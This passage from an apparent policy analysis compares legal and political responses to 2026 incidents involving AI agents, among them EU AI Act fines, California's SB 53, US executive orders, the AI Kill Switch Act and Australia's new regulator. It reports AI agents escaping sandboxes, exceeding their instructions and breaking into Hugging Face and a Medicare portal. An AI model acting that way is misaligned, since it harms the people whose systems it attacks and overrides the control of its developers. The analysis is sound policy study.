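When turnover is €500 million, 3% of it equals €15 million. At higher turnovers, the maximum is 3% of turnover.

| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
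| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The maximum fine is always at least €15 million, but the Commission can impose a smaller one. It could fine the smallest company in the table €200,000, for example. In setting the amount, it must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. The €15 million figure matters for a young company with a powerful model and few sales, because a maximum of 3% of turnover might be too low to deter infringements.

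The same maximum fine applies to a provider that refuses corrective measures or supplies incomplete information, according to TNW. The Commission can therefore fine a provider for evasive answers even while lawyers dispute whether the Act covered the original tests. Bonta has less leverage over the subpoena that he says OpenAI failed to answer properly, because he would have to ask a court to enforce it.

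### Where existing law falls short

Existing law deals reasonably well with companies that mislead the public, neglect safeguards or cause harm. Fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, and one state obtained an admission of more than 80 losses of control, all without a new statute. The cases may also clarify what a developer owes to third parties. If a California court rules that testing a dangerous model without live monitoring is an unfair practice, other developers will probably change their tests to avoid similar cases.

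These powers are much less useful before something goes wrong. An attorney general who suspects a violation can demand documents about an unreleased model, but consumer protection law gives no agency a routine right to test each new model before its release. The Commission can evaluate models, but its power to do so comes from the AI Act, not general law.

A subpoena also gives officials a record of past events but no warning of new ones. If an agent reaches the internet next month and does no damage, the developer has no duty under the Unfair Competition Law to tell anyone. California sued more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face, too late to warn a victim. A settlement or injunction could require OpenAI to report future near misses, but it would bind only OpenAI. Anthropic and Google could run similar tests without the same duty, which would partly justify Pusateri's complaint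 about being singled out.

OpenAI gave Bonta's office its count of loss-of-control incidents, and the office used that count against the company in the complaint. Without a safe harbour, other developers may be slower to volunteer such a number.

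## How legislators and agencies justify the proposals

President Trump's June order and a proposal that Senator Mark Warner made in July both rely on the NSA to assess powerful models before release, and both rest on a security argument. The order lets developers decline. Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants to make the testing compulsory, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Elsewhere, officials have given quite different reasons for similar measures. (In the table, the entries for the proposed ban on superintelligence reflect what the bill would prohibit.)

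| Text | Problem named | Party at fault | Value invoked | Measure | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Too little evidence about frontier risks | Nobody in particular | Flexibility with accountability | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | New security dangers from advanced AI | Foreign adversaries and criminals | Innovation and national security | Voluntary review before release | Agencies only |
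| Warner's proposal, July | Government cannot see how companies test | Not stated | Security | NSA testing before release | If enacted |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Models that do what their developers did not intend | The "rogue" model | Human life and the economy | Federal power to order a shutdown | If enacted |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Superintelligent AI and its precursors | Companies that build them | Precaution | Ban and pause | If enacted |
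| Executive Order 14434, 29 September | A name that undersells the technology | Nobody | Prestige | New federal vocabulary | Agencies only |
| Task force's statement, 9 October | Late notice of incidents | AI companies | Corporate responsibility | Immediate disclosure | No |
| European Commission's statements, autumn | Models that escape from tests and affect the EU market | Providers that may have assessed risks badly | Public safety | Demands for information, possible investigations | Yes, where the AI Act applies |
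| Australian prime minister's announcement, 10 November | A breach of a public service | Frontier companies | National control over AI | Mandatory standards and a regulator | Once parliament passes a law |

### The main arguments

American officials usually cite both national security and technological leadership. In the June order, as printed in the Federal Register, Trump credited the country's lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and identified the dangers as "external threats" and theft "by adversaries". The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, promises the "right balance between innovation and national security". Neither document names China, although Trump had used the same leadership argument twelve days earlier, citing competition with China,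 when he declined to sign the May draft, which contained a different version of the review.

After the Hugging Face breach, members of Congress argued that AI models could escape human control. Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, wrote that the bill dealt with a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend.

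The word "rogue" places the fault in the model, but OpenAI's staff also contributed by weakening the agents' refusals, giving some agents impossible tasks and resuming training after the first compromise. A shutdown power would not address those decisions, but independent audits might. Reuters describes the audit requirement as a separate bill from a bipartisan group of six House members, under which the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors.

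In Australia, the argument is about who directs the technology. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the task was to "shape AI rather than AI shape us" and spoke of "generational opportunities", Xinhua reported. He had made a similar case in July, before he knew about the Medicare breach, in a speech at the University of Sydney titled *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, 2026). In it, he recalled that Australia had made "a different choice" from Thatcher's Britain and Reagan's America in the 1980s.

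The Australian government was already talking about protection, but mainly of consumers. *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a joint release by several ministers, promises to "keep Australians safe" and singles out young people. The breach strengthened that argument because people enrolled in Medicare had no say in whether an OpenAI agent entered its statistics portal, whereas they can avoid a chatbot they distrust. European Commission officials make a similar point about bystanders by comparing an escaped model to a virus that has escaped from a laboratory.

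SB 53 has the most modest justification, because its supporters do not claim to know how dangerous frontier models are. Singer and colleagues trace the "trust but verify" approach to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which came before the law. California justified requiring companies to produce evidence by pointing to the lack of it, which lawmakers often cite as a reason to wait.

The events of 2026 support this reasoning but also show a weakness in how the legislature applied it. Singer and colleagues write that hypothetical risks have become "serious, documented concerns". But most of the evidence came from companies' voluntary disclosures, victims and outside researchers. By the end of November, no breakout had clearly met SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, so the law's reporting duty had produced little of the evidence it was meant to generate.

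A ban needs a stronger premise than any of these, namely that no test, report or shutdown switch could make a class of systems safe enough, or that nobody could find out in time whether they were. The 2026 incidents only weakly support that premise, since better containment might have stopped most of them. They more strongly support the narrower claim that leading developers have sometimes failed for weeks to notice what their own agents were doing.

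### The Trump administration's language over time

Before Mythos Preview, the administration presented regulation as the main threat. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that the future would be won "by building", not "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. That December, Trump signed the order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it he accused his predecessor of trying to "paralyze this industry" and said American leadership in AI would promote security and "dominance across many domains". The administration was already citing security, but as a benefit of building AI faster.

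Mythos Preview complicated Trump's effort to free the AI industry from government. By early May, 15 months after that effort began, Axios reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Officials were also drafting guidance that would let agencies use Anthropic's new models, even though the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk two months earlier.

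The June order reflects both positions. Trump wrote that advanced AI makes the nation stronger but also introduces "new national security considerations". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes this view of AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector. The service, which advises Congress, also found that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's revoked 2023 order. The fact sheet still contrasts the two presidents' approaches. The contrast is fair on reporting, which Biden's order required of companies and Trump's does not.

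The June order treats only people and foreign powers as threats. Section 1 covers adversaries, and section 4 covers criminals who use AI. The order does not address an agent that breaks into a system on its own, although in April Anthropic had published its account of a model that escaped a sandbox and then exceeded its instructions.

After the Hugging Face breach, the language in Congress changed within two days, but the White House's changed much more slowly. On 23 July an official said only that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. On 23 September, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that governments should not create new international bodies that could constrain innovation, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). He also listed American work on testing, cybersecurity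 and law enforcement against harmful uses, which is similar to the contents of the June order.

The September accord addressed uninstructed behaviour, since the companies promised to keep their models from accessing systems in unintended ways. In October the administration began to blame the companies. "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force wrote in a statement published on 9 October and quoted by Stan. This was 80 days after OpenAI identified the Hugging Face attackers as its own agents and one day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications.

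That timing suggests an incident involving a federal department mattered more to the White House than a more serious attack on a private company. The accumulation of cases could also explain it, because the Medicare breach had become public in between. The severe tone did not last, and by 12 November the task force was recommending lighter liability for companies that report incidents.

### What "super intelligence" changes in law

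Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), tells US agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and has little to do with security. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then let his Truth Social followers choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order cites no other consultation. The official fact sheet adds that the name "artificial intelligence" implies the tools merely copy human thinking.

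The order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. It does not amend any statute or change the wording of existing regulations, contracts and grants. It defines SI using the existing statutory definition of AI (15 U.S.C. 9401(3)), which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That probably includes an email provider's spam filter, which agencies would now call SI in their reports even though it is still AI under the US Code.

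The state laws' compute threshold and the NSA's capability threshold apply whatever federal agencies call the technology, so developers' duties have not changed.

The effects are practical for now. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey warns organisations to expect two sets of terms that may not always cover the same technology. For example, a hospital's contract might require its software supplier to report "AI incidents", while new federal guidance tells the supplier how to handle "SI incidents". The two phrases mean the same thing today but could come to mean different things if Congress wrote a new definition. The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose one, but his proposal has no legal effect unless Congress enacts it.

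The new term also confuses the debate about a ban. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar want to ban "superintelligence", which most people take to mean a system far more capable than humans. A court would apply the definition in their bill, not the one in Trump's order. But voters who read that the government uses "super intelligence" for routine tasks such as sorting mail may reasonably wonder what the bill would ban.

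### How far the reasons predict the measures

Security arguments alone give little indication of which policy someone will propose. They are used to justify a voluntary review in Trump's order, compulsory testing in Warner's proposal and a federal off switch in Lieu's bill. Someone who thought the danger great enough could also use them to justify a ban.

The stated justifications do not settle the details of a scheme, such as how long early access should last. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts of the June order gave the government 90 days of early access, compared with 30 in the final text. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the signed order is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. If that draft was the 90-day version, almost the same statement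 of purpose accompanied a review period three times as long.

The party at fault is a better guide to what governments propose. If the threat is a foreign hacker, the developer looks like an ally, so it makes sense to offer defenders early access, coordinate patches and prosecute criminals, as the June order does. Imposing duties on the developer makes more sense if it failed to control its own agent. Australia's plan and the bills on audits and shutdowns fit this pattern.

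Suppose a test shows that an unreleased model can shut down a power grid. An official worried about foreign hackers would keep the result secret and warn the utilities. One who wanted evidence for future laws would ask the company to publish a summary, and one worried about losing control of the model would check whether the company could switch it off. A supporter of prohibition would say the company should never have trained it. The first two responses conflict, although both officials might say their aim is public safety.

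However, whether a measure is binding depends largely on which body issues it and what powers that body has, not on whether it assigns blame. The task force's statement is the harshest of the American texts, but it binds nobody because, as Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, the task force has no statutory authority. California's legislature passed a binding law without blaming anyone.

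That explanation is also incomplete, because the executive branch had binding powers over model releases and used them in June, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic. Section 3(c) of the June order, which rules out reading the order as authorising mandatory licensing, was a choice as well as a legal limit. How far officials trust companies to act voluntarily probably explains more than the danger those officials describe.

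### Whether security language hides regulation

Critics of the June order object that talk of security lets officials regulate in private. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* calls developers "voluntold", meaning the government volunteered them, and points out that a secret benchmark determines which models count. A company that misjudges its own model could break its voluntary commitment without realising. A Lawfare analysis that Pompilio recommends makes a related complaint in its title, "AI Governance by Phone Call".

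The order itself is a poor example of concealment, because the Federal Register printed it in full on 5 June, three days after Trump signed it. The published text includes the names of the responsible agencies and the limits on their authority. Readers can also see that the benchmarking process is classified, and can debate whether it should be.

The criticism is much stronger against the unpublished framework that followed. Section 3(b) of the order calls for confidentiality to protect the models that developers hand over, but this does not justify keeping the scheme's rules secret. Showing those rules mainly to the largest developers is also hard to reconcile with the fact sheet's promise that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

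Security agencies can explain themselves in public when they choose to. In October, the NSA joined NIST and CISA in publishing detailed guidance on control incidents, covering failures as sensitive as anything in the framework. The White House chose to keep the framework secret. A bill such as Warner's would at least put the main rules before Congress, even if the tests stayed classified.

### Whether the incidents served older plans

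Opponents of new rules can make the opposite complaint, that politicians used the break-ins to pass measures they already wanted. The dates partly support this. Warner proposed NSA testing before OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, then said the incident was "precisely why" such testing was needed. Lieu and his co-sponsor proposed the AI Kill Switch Act two days after the disclosure. That is fast for a bill with its own definition of loss of control, though a short bill can be written quickly.

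Australia's standards also predate the scandal. The Australian Labor Party's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026) is dated 15 July, eight weeks before OpenAI told the government about the Medicare breach. It says the standards will "speed up approvals" and make it easier to verify compliance with energy, water, safety and other requirements. In November the new protections became part of the same project. The ACTU, the country's trade union federation, welcomes them in *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* as an addition to the "AI Standards legislation".

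OpenAI's breach led Australia to expand a plan that had mostly concerned data centres. The government added mandatory incident reporting, security controls during development and a regulator to enforce both. The Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) presents the regulator as a response to the breach, and White says the same of the security obligations. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) also mentions growing unease abroad after the other hacking incidents. The government reused an existing legislative vehicle, which is ordinary practice and quicker than starting again.

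The complaint does not apply to Trump's June order or California's SB 53, because both were in place before anyone outside the companies knew of the break-ins. The order responded to Mythos Preview, and SB 53 was ten months old when Hugging Face announced its breach.

Someone who proposed a rule before an accident may have seen the accident coming, so the rule is better judged by whether it would have helped than by when it was drafted. Warner's proposal does badly by that standard because, like the voluntary review, it is tied to public release and would have missed the prototype in the Hugging Face attack. His statement also called for government visibility "throughout the process", which would have covered the prototype, but that is a much larger demand than a test before release.

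The AI Kill Switch Act targets the right kind of failure, but a shutdown order under it would probably have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would apply to models that put human life or the economy at risk, and the known damage at Hugging Face was far smaller. The attack had also wound down on 12 July, nine days before OpenAI publicly identified its agents. Homeland Security could have ordered a shutdown in time only if OpenAI had noticed the attack and reported it within hours. The bill therefore depends on a reporting duty that federal law does not yet impose.
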